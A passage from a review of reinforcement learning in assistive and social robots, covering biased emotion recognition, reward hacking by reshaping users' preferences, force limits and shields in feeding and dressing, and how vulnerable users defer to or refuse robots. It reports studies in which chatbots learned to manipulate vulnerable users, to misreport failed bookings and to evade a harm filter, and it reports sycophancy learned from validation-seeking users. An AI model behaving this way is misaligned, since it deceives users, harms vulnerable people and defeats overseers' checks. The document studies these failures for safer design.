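Rewards based on people's expressions also depend on software to recognise those expressions. Ritschel lists several sources of noise: people may react to something other than the robot, the camera may have a poor view, and the software that interprets the image is only approximate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but systematic errors are worse because the robot learns the wrong thing from them.

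The systematic errors are large for older adults. In *Faces or Models?*, Wang (2026) tested five publicly available models on 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults posing different expressions. All five were less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on those aged 19 to 31, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points. One model's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 78.2%, so its error rate nearly tripled.

Some of this gap comes from the faces themselves, since human raters also did worse on older faces, by 8.6 points, and older people varied more in how they posed anger, fear and happiness. But on some expressions the models' performance dropped much more than the human raters' did, and the kind of error depended on the training data. Models trained on AffectNet, a large collection of internet photographs, classified older people's neutral faces as sad or angry 62% of the time. Models trained on another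 collection, RAF-DB, tended to miss fear, disgust and anger. A robot could therefore wrongly detect distress or fail to notice it, depending on which photographs its developers used.

Suppose a companion robot earns 1 point for a happy face, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a sad or angry one. An older man is listening contentedly to music with his face at rest. If the robot interrupts with a joke, he smiles 40% of the time and is annoyed 60% of the time, so joking earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the robot's software reads faces accurately, leaving him alone earns 0, so the robot learns to keep quiet. But if the software misreads his resting face as sad or angry 62% of the time, leaving him alone earns an average of −0.62, and the robot learns to interrupt.

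Wang retrained only the last layer of each model on photographs of older people, which reduced the age gap from between 11 and 21 points to 4 or less. Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, also found the biggest problems with neutral, sad and angry older faces. They improved accuracy by using age in training, even though the ages were only software estimates. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025), a systematic review, reports that commercial systems were also less reliable when they labelled an older face as angry or neutral.

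Wang tested older faces from the same set of studio photographs as Gaya-Morey and colleagues. The people in these photographs posed under even lighting. A robot in a care home would also have to handle poor light, faces turned sideways and conditions such as Parkinson's disease, which often reduces facial movement.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues point out that children are also under-represented in the training photographs. Autistic children's expressions can differ from those of other children, and an autistic child may look away from a robot while listening closely. A robot whose reward depends on smiles and eye contact could then treat good teaching as a failure. Developers cannot assume that the error rates for older adults apply to these children. They would need to measure errors with the children who will use the robot, and compare the software's readings with those of parents or therapists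 who know each child.

### Raising the reward by changing the user

Ordinary RL treats a person's preferences as fixed, but a robot that spends months with someone can change them. This is a problem even if the reward is measured perfectly. A robot coach rewarded for a patient's satisfaction could increase it by helping the patient climb stairs again, which is slow and sometimes painful, or by persuading the patient that climbing stairs doesn't matter.

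Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. At first he objects, so the system loses 100 points. After that he approves, and each further exposure earns 100. The total over three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises his total approval over those steps will change him. An algorithm can do this without any intention to manipulate him, just by finding that the later rewards outweigh the first loss.

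A ban on influence would not work either, because tutors and therapists are there to change people. A patient who is afraid to move an injured arm needs to become less afraid. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and found flaws in all of them. Applied to an exercise coach, the options look like this:

| What counts | What could go wrong |
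|---|---|
| The patient's view at each moment | The robot gains by making the patient easier to please |
| The patient's view at the end | Earlier objections disappear if the robot changes the patient's mind |
| The patient's view at the start | A patient who starts out discouraged stays that way |
| The views the patient would have had without the robot | The robot gets no credit for building new confidence |
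| The patient's view at each moment, with no influence on it allowed | There may be almost nothing the robot can do |
| Only the patient's next reaction | The robot ignores harm that appears later |
| One standard chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and may choose badly |
| Only changes that every possible version of the patient would accept | Doing nothing may be the only choice left |

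Shortening the period over which the robot adds up rewards is a partial remedy. A bandit, which considers only the immediate reward, cannot learn a plan to wear down someone's ambitions over several weeks. But it can still learn behavior like clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later.

Experiments on language models, not robots, show that training can produce this kind of behaviour. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots trained on approval from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, a chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence when the user wanted that encouragement. In a booking task, it learned to report that a failed booking had succeeded.

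Williams and colleagues then simulated therapy users of whom only 2% were vulnerable, meaning that they would give positive feedback for harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what they said and gave harmful advice only to them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change. The researchers acknowledge that some of their simulated feedback was unrealistic, but the result depends only on a few real users giving positive feedback for harmful advice.

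Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when the model cannot tell what each user wants. Some of their simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The team varied the share of these users in training from 0% to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts in which people described a conflict. Reddit readers had already decided who was at fault in each one.

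Before training, the model sided with about 34% of the people at fault. This share rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seeking users in training. People who explicitly asked for honesty got almost no protection. Across the runs that included such users, support for people at fault rose by 11 points when they asked for honesty and by 13 when they made no request. The model could still distinguish people at fault from those who were not, but it had become more lenient with both.

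When users stated their goals during training, the model mostly targeted the people who wanted validation, much as Williams and colleagues had found. A robot that recognises each user and remembers what they like might similarly learn whom it can safely flatter, whereas one that learns a single policy from many anonymous visitors may become too agreeable with everyone.

Most of the learning robots built so far have little scope for manipulation. A bandit that chooses between six speaking styles cannot invent a lie, and a tutor that only chooses levels can do little harm beyond boring or frustrating a child. A robot that composes its own speech and learns from people's approval would have about as much scope for manipulation as these chatbots. It might have more influence, since students in one study became more open with a robot over two weeks and less open with a chatbot.

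### Better rewards and their limits

The most common remedy is to add objectives. ARI's effort term is one example, and it prevents the worst overwork. In a much larger test, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot partly on the heart reactions that users can add to its messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the team trained a model to predict them and combined its prediction with separate rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3).

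With a weight of 0.1 on predicted hearts, real users gave 9.7% more hearts. With a weight of 0.3, they gave 28% more, but the helpfulness score fell further than it did at 0.1. Safety fell in both versions. Optimising too strongly for hearts also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The prediction penalised appropriate refusals as well, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal.

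The other objectives limited the damage, but a weighted sum always allows the system to trade one objective for another. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over several time periods, instead of one reaction. Developers can then see more easily which behaviour the system has learned to exploit and change that behaviour's weight. A robot tutor, for example, might track a child's smiles today, mistakes this week and whether the child still wants to play next month.

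A hard limit removes the trade. One rule could prevent ARI from asking for more than one repetition above what the patient managed last time, and another could make it stop the exercise when a patient mentions pain. At present, the answer "Still painful and I could do with a drink" becomes an effort rating of 7. If the patient has done all the repetitions they could, the reward is then −0.07, close to zero. A therapist would probably stop and ask about the pain. Such limits are easy to check, but they cover only harms that developers have anticipated and the robot can detect.

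Clinical outcomes are closer to what matters, but they are too rare for a robot to learn much from them. If a physiotherapist measures a patient's shoulder after six weeks of daily sessions, ARI will have made 756 decisions (18 in each of 42 sessions) before it receives one measurement. Han and colleagues report a similar problem with long-term signals, such as whether users come back, which are much harder to predict than hearts.

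Outcomes are more useful for checking a reward than for replacing it. If patients whose sessions earned high rewards recover no better than others with similar injuries, the developers have probably chosen the wrong reward. This check needs many patients, and it helps only if the developers are willing to change the reward.

Expert review can find problems sooner. Williams and colleagues tried an automated version, using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples, even up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved scores on safety tests.

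Those reviewers were language models, and a therapist would probably notice more. Therapists' time is expensive, but one of their most valuable reviews would take only a few minutes. Before any training, developers could show a therapist a table like those above and ask whether the cases are in the right order. Anyone who teaches children with learning difficulties would probably object to a reward that ranks a child who is angry after losing above one who is happy after winning.

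Finally, users could change the reward themselves. The people who met the two hospital robots were almost evenly split between them, so a setting for how often the robot speaks up would suit more people than any single value. Similarly, a patient could choose a gentle or demanding session.

But people may ask for something that does them no good. When users in Zhang and colleagues' experiments said they wanted validation, the model trained on stated goals sided with them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. A robot that learns from its user could also influence the setting, for example by making demanding sessions unpleasant until the patient chose gentle ones. Developers could reduce this risk by having the patient and therapist agree on the setting away from the robot, and by scoring gentle and demanding sessions so that neither choice gives the robot more reward.

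## Whether exploration and physical contact can be kept safe

Even with a good reward, a learning robot has to try actions whose effects it does not yet know. If it is holding a fork near someone's face or pulling a sleeve over a person's stiff shoulder, one bad try can hurt that person. Developers therefore do most of the trial and error in simulation, and limit what the finished policy can make the robot do when it touches a person.

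### Feeding, dressing and handing over objects

A feeding robot has to pick up food and then bring it to the person's mouth. On real robots, researchers seem to have used trial and error mainly for picking up the food. *Adaptive Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2019) treats this step as a bandit problem, in which the robot looks at an unfamiliar piece of food, chooses one of several ways to pick it up, and learns from whether it succeeded. A failed attempt usually results in nothing worse than a dropped slice of banana. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) let the robot ask the user for help, and modelled how much work each question would cause. They tested this approach with 19 people, one of whom had severe mobility limitations.

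Experimenting at the mouth is much riskier. *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2025) cites ethical and safety concerns about trying different methods on real users, and offers a simulated soft head with a moving jaw instead. *WAFFLE* (2025) deals with when to offer each bite, but uses supervised learning, not RL. Two people with motor impairments took part in its second evaluation.

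Dressing robots usually pull one sleeve up one arm. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose state is a point cloud of the arm, garment and gripper from a depth camera. Each action moves and rotates the gripper slightly. The robot earns most of its reward for how far the sleeve has travelled, and loses some for coming too close or pulling too hard.

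*Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) describes a robot that learned to take objects from a simulated person, whose movements came from recordings of real handovers. The robot first learned by imitating a motion planner while the person's hand was still, then used RL to learn to handle a moving hand. Most people who tried the real robot preferred it to the closest alternative.

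### Why the training happens in simulation

A robot that is still learning to lift people may handle them dangerously. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid, AIREC, to move a person from a bed to a wheelchair, running 2,048 simulations at once for about an hour. They also trained a comparison version whose reward for the transfer depended only on the person's distance from the goal. Of the five policies trained this way on the longer of two routes, one carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles, two threw them into the air, one flipped them through a full circle, and one succeeded.

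Part of the solution was to reward the robot for moving the person only if it stayed close to their body. The real robot has so far moved only a 15 kg mannequin, and it can lift only about 35 kg, much less than most adults weigh. It also replayed a movement from the simulation without adjusting to what it sensed.

Assistive Gym, which Erickson and colleagues released in 2020, was the common early simulator for this kind of research. It covers tasks such as dressing and bathing, and developers can train the robot and the simulated person together. A drawback of training them together is that the simulated person may learn to help that particular robot, for example by moving their mouth to the spoon.

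Researchers still use Assistive Gym, as Hao and colleagues did for some of their tests, but there is no longer one standard simulator. *GenPHRI* also lists RCareWorld, which has its own human models and care tasks. For *Assistax*, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) built five tasks inspired by Assistive Gym that run on graphics processors, and they report training up to 25 times as fast. They gave the simulated people various disabilities and preferences, and found that robots did worse with people whose combination of preferences was new to the robots. Assistax is fast partly because it uses simple rigid shapes, so it cannot simulate clothes.

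Cloth is a problem even for simulators that include it. Hao and colleagues found that simulated garments did not produce realistic forces and that the simulation became unstable when the arm moved.

Simulation protects people while the robot explores, but the finished policy may behave differently on a real arm. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) calls these two problems safe exploration and safe execution. Developers can make a policy safer by adding a penalty to the reward, constraining expected harm, or using a shield that checks each action.

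### A penalty in the reward

A penalty reduces the robot's reward when it presses too hard. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (Qin, Ban and colleagues, 2024), a robot feeds or washes simulated people and loses reward for forces above about 10 newtons, roughly the weight of ten small apples. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) describes a humanoid that earns reward for touching people within a comfortable range of force and loses it for touching them with the wrong part of its body.

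Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a robot arm to pick small objects out of a person's open hand. They set the limit at 50 N, above which they expected discomfort. For a contact with force F, their formula simplifies to:

Safety reward = 50 − F

The reward function gives the simulated robot 40 points for a touch at 10 N and deducts 20 for one at 70 N. Adding this force term cut the share of attempts in which the robot exceeded 50 N from 52% to 13%. Doubling the term's weight and adding terms for smooth movement and a gentler approach reduced the share to 0.2%.

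However, other rewards can outweigh a penalty. This robot also earns 500 points for reaching the object. With the safety term doubled, reaching the object but hitting the hand with 200 N, four times the limit, earns 500 + 2 × (50 − 200) = 200 points, ignoring the smaller terms. That is still a better score than never reaching the object. The robot would lose points overall only if the force exceeded 300 N.

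### A constraint on expected harm

A constraint separates harm from reward. The robot has to find the policy that will:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the harm at that step, γ is the discount factor, E is the average over many episodes, and d is the largest average harm the developers will accept. *FISAR* (2020) sets out this problem, known as a constrained Markov decision process. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this formulation is one of the most popular ways to define safety in RL because the limit on harm has the same mathematical form as the reward.

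A common way to keep average harm within a limit d is to subtract a penalty, λ × harm, from the reward. During training, λ rises when average harm is above d and falls when it is below. Developers don't have to guess how large the penalty should be, but they still have to choose d.

Both penalties and constraints can allow a rare serious injury, because both depend on averages. Suppose that a feeding robot earns 10 points per bite and loses 1 point for each newton of force on the person's lips. It could learn either of these policies:

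| Policy | Force on the lips | Average force | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 N at every bite | 4 N | 6 |
| Usually gentle | 1 N at 999 bites, 200 N at one | 1.2 N | 8.8 |

The policy that occasionally stabs the person in the mouth incurs a smaller penalty than the other policy, and both satisfy a constraint of 5 N on average force. At 90 bites a day, the policy that stabs would hurt the person about every 11 days.

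Penalising the square of the force helps, because the steady policy then loses 16 points per bite and the dangerous one loses an average of 41. But if the 200 N stab came only once in 3,000 bites, or about once a month, the dangerous policy would lose an average of only 14.3 points per bite and would again score better.

A robot that uses less force on average can still exert high forces more often. Mulkana and colleagues compared their robot with one trained by constrained policy optimization (CPO), a well-known constrained RL method. In simulation, the CPO robot had a lower average force (6.1 N against 9.9 N) but exceeded 50 N in 2.4% of attempts, compared with 0.2% for theirs.

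Developers can define harm more strictly. If cₜ is 1 whenever the force exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, the constraint limits how often the force is too high, but 51 N counts the same as 200 N. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) describes constraints that apply at every step instead of over a whole episode, and presents them as essential for avoiding accidents. Even these constraints only limit an average over everything that could happen at that step, including the small chance that the person suddenly turns their head.

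### A shield that checks each action

A shield checks the action that the policy has chosen, and blocks or changes it if it breaks a limit. Mulkana and colleagues limited the gripper's kinetic energy:

½mv² ≤ 0.30 joules

With a moving mass of 0.93 kg, the speed can be at most 0.80 m/s. If the policy outputs a speed of 1.2 m/s, the shield reduces it to 0.80 m/s and keeps the direction. The developers can add this check without retraining the robot.

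In simulation, the policy succeeded in 87.7% of attempts (87.2% in the results table) and exceeded the force limit in 0.2%. The team then tested the policy and shield together on a real robot. Twelve healthy participants each held out five kinds of object in two positions, three times each, for a total of 360 handovers. The force perpendicular to the palm stayed below 10 N in every handover and below 7 N in 95% of them.

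These results are encouraging because the highest force was only a fifth of the limit. But 360 handovers are too few to rule out rare failures. If one handover in 500 exceeded the limit, there would be none in 360 handovers about half the time. The participants had also been told to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot. In separate tests of its accuracy, the robot missed its target position by more than a centimetre half the time.

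Mulkana and colleagues say that the shield guarantees a safe force, but an energy limit alone cannot guarantee this. A gripper with 0.30 joules of kinetic energy exerts an average of 30 N if it stops over 1 cm, but 100 N if it stops over 3 mm. A gripper that slowly crushes a hand against a table has almost no kinetic energy, however hard it pushes. A robot therefore also needs a limit on measured force.

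The task was an industrial one, such as picking up screws. Mulkana and colleagues mention dressing and bathing only as possible future uses.

### The 2023 dressing study

Sun, Wang and colleagues had already used a check on each action in dressing in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023). They used RL in simulation to train a policy to pull a sleeve up a motionless arm, with only camera data as input because the simulated forces were unrealistic. They then recorded 264 dressing trials with 11 volunteers and used these to train a second model to predict the force each action would cause. The robot mixed random actions into some of these trials, so some exploration did take place on people.

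At each step, the finished robot samples possible actions and discards any with a predicted force above 5.4 N. It then takes the remaining action that the policy rates highest. In 4% of steps, every sampled action was over the limit, and the robot took the one with the lowest predicted force. Stopping would often be safer, although a robot that stops while a sleeve is caught may keep pulling on the arm.

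Ten new participants then took part in 240 trials, a third of which used this method. The robot covered 81% of the arm on average, compared with 71% for each of two versions without the force check. Its force exceeded 5.4 N by an average of 0.089 N per step, against 0.34 and 0.39 N for those versions. This is a clear improvement, but the measure is again an average. Over 100 steps, the same average could come from an excess of 0.089 N at every step or a single excess of 8.9 N.

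Sun and colleagues also compared several kinds of protection in simulation. They trained each policy in one simulator and moved it to another with different physics, to imitate the move to the real world:

| Protection | Arm covered | Average force above the limit | Training runs in the second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 45.45 | 0 |
| Penalty | 58% | 7.51 | 7,987 |
| Constraint on expected force | 52% | 4.83 | 8,278 |
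| Check on each action | 74% | 2.65 | 225 |

The forces are in the simulator's own units. A different version with a penalty covered 77% of the arm, but its average excess was 24.60. Checking each action gave the best compromise and needed far less data. But the methods also differed in how they learned, so the check may not explain all of the advantage.

### Later dressing robots

Sun and colleagues required people to hold an arm still, which those who need help with dressing often cannot do. Hao and colleagues, from the same university, therefore used a policy trained in simulation to dress eight volunteers who moved their arms. They recorded 192 trials and improved the policy by offline RL. They assessed how well the dressing was going partly with a model that interprets images, and they reduced the reward for excessive force.

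Hao and colleagues tested their new method with 12 new participants, using it in 168 of 264 trials. It covered 85% of the arm on average, and participants rated it better than the 2023 method. They argue that predicting the force of each action works less well when the arm moves, because the robot can't predict where the arm will be next. Their policy instead responds to the force it measures. Each trial stopped if the force exceeded 18 N or the participant asked to stop, but no model checked each action beforehand. The newer robot therefore handles arm movement better but relies more on its learned policy.

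In *Dressing in Motion*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the 2023 study's, trained a dressing robot on 210 human demonstrations instead of using RL. They argue that a simple reward cannot fully describe good dressing, and that RL needs a more faithful simulation than is available. With nine participants moving their arms, the robot covered 88% of the arm on average.

None of these three papers reports any participant with a disability that makes dressing difficult. The test participants were aged 19 to 36 in the 2023 study and 21 to 39 in the 2025 one. *Dressing in Motion* does not give ages. Sun and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their participants were younger than the likely users, and expected the force model to work for older people if it was trained on data from them. A camera can capture the size and shape of an older person's arm but not whether raising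 it above a certain height hurts the shoulder.

Robots that lift and steady people seem to be at an even earlier stage. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) describes training with simulated people who move actively, but reports only preliminary use on a real robot.

### What a force limit misses

Researchers do not agree on how much force is safe. The 2023 dressing robot avoided forces above 5.4 N and stopped at 15 N. Hao and colleagues stopped their robot at 18 N, Mulkana and colleagues set a limit of 50 N, and *Dressing in Motion* set one of 120 N. These teams measured force differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

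Pain also depends on where the robot presses. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets its force limits at 35% of published thresholds for the onset of pain. The limit is 35 N on the forearm and upper arm, where the threshold is 100 N, and 21 N on the abdomen, where it is 60 N. The best of the three systems tested, none of them trained by RL for this task, completed 102 of 140 simulated washing tasks. In only 79 of these did the robot also touch the right part of the body and stay within the limit.

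A single threshold for each body part is still too crude for many patients. Someone with fragile skin or an inflamed joint may be hurt well below it, and someone with nerve damage may be injured without feeling pain.

The timing of a force also matters. Zhang, Dai and colleagues recommend limits on how fast a force rises and on its impulse, which is force multiplied by time. A 15 N limit on force allows a 10 N force whether it lasts a tenth of a second or a minute, but the impulse is 1 newton-second in the first case and 600 in the second.

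The person may also move suddenly. Hao and colleagues' robot took about a second to choose each action, and an arm that jerks at half a metre per second travels 50 cm in that time. The robot's motors were set to yield under pressure, which helps between decisions. The researchers used large arm movements to imitate tremor, spasticity and changes of posture, but a healthy volunteer, unlike a person having a spasm, can stop moving when the sleeve catches.

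A force limit also depends on accurate sensing. Hao and colleagues' robot estimated force from the effort of its motors, and the researchers smoothed the readings over time to reduce noise. Smoothing can hide a short spike. If each new reading counts for 20% of the smoothed value, a jump from 0 to 30 N first registers as 6 N. A sensor in the robot's wrist also cannot distinguish a sleeve pulling evenly on the whole forearm from one bending back a thumb.

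Finally, a robot that stays within every limit can still greatly distress a person. Someone who wakes up confused to find a machine pulling at their clothes may be terrified even if it pulls with a force of only 2 N. Participants in the dressing studies rated their comfort afterwards, but they had volunteered and knew what the robot would do. Mulkana and colleagues plan to ask people about comfort in future work.

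### Limits on exploration in social behaviour

A robot that never touches anyone can also do harm by exploring. It might tease a child who has just lost a game, or give a discouraged patient a harder exercise. Developers can't measure this kind of harm with a force sensor, so they have to limit what the robot may try.

The simplest safeguard is a list of approved actions. The shopping-mall robot Sota, for instance, could choose only among six ways of speaking, all fairly harmless. But an action that is fine in one situation may be hurtful in another. Tega, a robot that tutored children in Spanish, had seven reactions, including a yawn, and at first chose mostly at random. In the first session, about one reaction in nine would have been a random yawn, whatever the child had just done.

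Developers can prevent this by making the list depend on the situation. The software could remove yawning after a wrong answer, or jokes after a patient mentions pain, before the robot chooses. This works like a shield, but it fails if the robot misreads the situation. A human supervisor with a veto could catch some of these mistakes.

A limit on difficulty restricts how far the robot can go beyond what the person has recently managed. The tutor Kiwi could give a child any of five levels. If Kiwi could only have moved one level up from the child's last success, a child who struggled at level 1 would never have faced level 5. The robot would also have had fewer options to compare. However, a strong child would need at least four successful games to climb from level 1 to level 5. If the reward favours levels that are too hard, as Kiwi's did, the limit would only slow its effect.

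Stopping rules end an activity, a session or exploration. Kiwi moved on to something else after too many mistakes. A stricter rule might end the session after three failed games in a row, but a child who fails 30% of games at random would trigger it in about one in five 13-game sessions. Developers have to decide whether ending those sessions early is better than letting a child fail a fourth time. Stopping early is probably better if the user is a patient in pain.

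Some robots explore for a fixed period and then stop learning. Their behaviour is easier to check afterwards, but they can't adjust when the user recovers or gets worse. Developers could let them explore again briefly after each review by a therapist.

In 2021, Akalin and Loutfi found that social robotics researchers gave little attention to safety constraints, since they could usually step in. This has changed for physical contact. By 2025, there was enough research on safe learning in tasks with sustained contact for Zhang, Dai and colleagues to write a survey of it. The three dressing teams and Mulkana and colleagues all set explicit force limits.

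Social behaviour shows much less sign of change. Shields and constraints on expected harm seem to be rare in social robots that learn. Recent robots mostly avoid the problem by choosing between a few mild actions or by not exploring at all. Kiwi did explore, in family homes without an operator. Its main safeguards were its fixed set of games and its rule for moving on. These kept any one game from going badly wrong, but they did not prevent weeks of games that may have been too hard.

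## What vulnerable users can understand, refuse and recover from

When a learning robot starts to behave badly, the person using it can usually notice, object and switch it off. Much of the research relies on this. Interactive RL counts an objection as a negative reward, and the SPARC system carries out an action unless somebody cancels it.

To act as a check on a robot, a user has to know roughly what it should be doing, feel free to contradict it, and be able to stop it in time. A small child may not meet the first two conditions. A person with dementia may have forgotten what the robot did last week, and someone who needs a robot's arm to eat may be unable to push it away. If the robot treats silence as approval, it will also learn to repeat mistakes that such users can't object to.

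### Children who agree with robots, and children who don't

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors gave the same wrong answer. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated this test with 60 adults and 43 children aged 7 to 9. Some participants took it alone, and others sat with three small humanoid robots that followed a script. A third group, all adults, sat with human actors. The robots and actors gave a wrong answer in 12 of the 18 trials.

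The adults made more mistakes with human actors but not with robots. The children answered 87% of the 12 trials correctly when alone and 75% with the robots, which is about three mistakes per child instead of one and a half. Of the wrong answers they gave with the robots, 74% matched the robots' own. Children did no worse when the robots were right, so the robots' presence alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

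The effect is real but modest, since the children still answered correctly three times out of four. Vollmer and colleagues note that the children may have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots. The study also had no comparison group of children sitting with other children.

Adults can also conform to robots when there is no obviously right answer. In another 2018 experiment, Salomons and colleagues had people play a guessing game with three robots. People changed their answer to match the robots' 29% of the time, compared with 6% when they couldn't see the robots' answers, and many stopped conforming after the robots got one wrong. No one seems to have closely repeated the line test with children of other ages, or with a robot the children know well.

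Children can be quite willing to defy a robot at home. In *Designing Robots for Families*, a 2026 study in which eight families tried a reminder robot, one boy answered a bedtime reminder with "shut up, robot". Another child explained why the reminders didn't motivate him much: "After all, it won't hit me". Several parents complained that the robot couldn't enforce anything, although families also felt that children took reminders better from the robot than from a parent.

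Vollmer's robots did not learn, and nothing in the family study indicates that its robot used RL. The results matter for RL because a robot rewarded for a child's "yes" would learn which way of asking produces one. Suppose a child wants another game 60% of the time and answers a plain question honestly, but says yes 80% of the time when the robot adds that it would love to play. The robot will learn to add this, and one time in five the child will say yes despite wanting to stop.

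### Following a robot that has just failed

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether adults would follow a robot they had reason to doubt. The robot first guided each person to a room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke, and each person had to choose between following the robot and leaving the way they had come in.

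All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it fail minutes earlier. Based on those 13, the share of similar people who would follow a robot after seeing it fail is probably at least 79%. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. The researchers could not explain this, and one of them told the Georgia Tech Research Institute, "We don't know why people trust or don't trust machines."

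Later work is consistent with the 2016 experiment, but it comes from the same group. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated emergency in which the robot sometimes sent people away from where an animated crowd was heading. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself. In a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Alan Wagner, an author of both studies, still concluded that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't. No one seems to have independently replicated the 2016 experiment.

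A hidden researcher controlled the 2016 robot, so it was not learning either. Healthy adults who had just seen it make a mistake still followed its next instruction, at least in an emergency with little time to think, so developers of learning robots may not be able to rely on users to catch early mistakes. Explanations that make people more obedient, as in the finding above, help them only when the robot is right, so the explanations that developers often suggest for learning robots could also lead users to follow wrong instructions.

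### A reminder robot that kept asking

If a robot's behaviour changes a little each week, people with dementia may not notice, because they would have to remember how it behaved before. They may also forget that they have already refused something.

Brian, a robot from Goldie Nejat's research group, shows how a design can handle refusal badly even when nobody intends harm. It was an ancestor of the card-game robot Brian 2.0 and had a human-like face, arms and upper body. *An Intelligent Socially Assistive Robot for Health Care* (Terao, Trejos and colleagues, 2008) describes its four "drives": to remind someone to take a walk, to take their medication and to go to the doctor, and to keep them company. The robot's state combined the current drive, the emotion it was displaying (happy, neutral, sad or angry) and how open the person seemed, rated on a four-level scale based on posture. The design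 used Q-learning to choose among four possible actions in each state.

Thirty people aged 17 to 68 tried the robot, Brian, answering "yes" if a reminder had worked and "no" if it hadn't. Only a "yes" satisfied the drive and let Brian move on, so Brian tried again after a "no". It usually took two or three attempts to get a "yes", and an angry manner succeeded only once. The paper gives the example of a nursing-home resident who refuses to answer, and says the robot must then change its emotion "in order to complete its task".

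In a related experiment by Nejat and Ficocelli, Brian also reminded people to use the bathroom. Akalin and Loutfi report that the other reminders worked within one or two attempts but this one took longer, which the researchers attributed to people's discomfort. A carer who saw that discomfort would probably drop the subject for a while, whereas Brian's design favoured repeating the reminder.

Nobody was harmed in these experiments. The participants were volunteers, and their "no" partly served to keep the demonstration going. The designers had also fixed the Q-values in advance for the bathroom experiment, so Brian's persistence came from the design rather than from learning. But University of Toronto Magazine's *Meet Brian, the Social Robot* reports that Nejat wanted Brian to help older people with cognitive impairment. Some of them might say yes just to end the questions.

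Brian could also detect a wordless refusal. Its cameras registered when someone had turned more than 15 degrees away, and its software counted this towards the lowest level of openness. The software used that level to choose Brian's next behaviour, although it could have treated turning away as a request to stop. The tea-making robot Casper had a similar fault, receiving a negative reward both when the person made a mistake and when they declined to continue.

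### Making a refusal count

Asking again isn't always wrong. A nurse whose patient refuses a heart tablet, for example, will usually come back later. Repeated asking is a problem with a robot like Brian because nothing ever makes it stop.

Suppose a "yes" earns 10 points, the person says yes 30% of the time however often the robot asks, and each "no" costs c points. With the discount factor of 0.8 that Terao and colleagues used, the value V of asking until the person agrees is:

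V = 0.3 × 10 − 0.7c + 0.7 × 0.8 × V

| Cost of each "no" | Stop after the first "no" | Keep asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −1.1 |

With a penalty of 0 or 2, the robot does best by asking until the person gives in. With a penalty of 5, it does best by never asking, and the person misses their medication. No penalty value makes it ask once and then stop, because the robot can't distinguish the situation after a refusal from the one before, so if asking was worthwhile the first time, it still is.

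If developers add the refusal to the state, the robot might learn that second attempts rarely work. But if people with dementia often give in at the second attempt, it would learn to persist with them in particular. A rule outside the reward is safer. After a "no", the software could close the reminder and, if it is medically important, tell a carer, who decides whether to try again.

A robot that is rewarded when people say "yes" could raise its reward by asking in ways that they find hard to refuse, such as looking sad. Developers can remove this incentive by giving the same reward for a clear "no" as for a clear "yes". This still rewards the robot for asking understandably, without rewarding it for changing the answer. The method suits activities such as a walk or a game, where the person's choice should decide what happens.

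### People who depend on the robot

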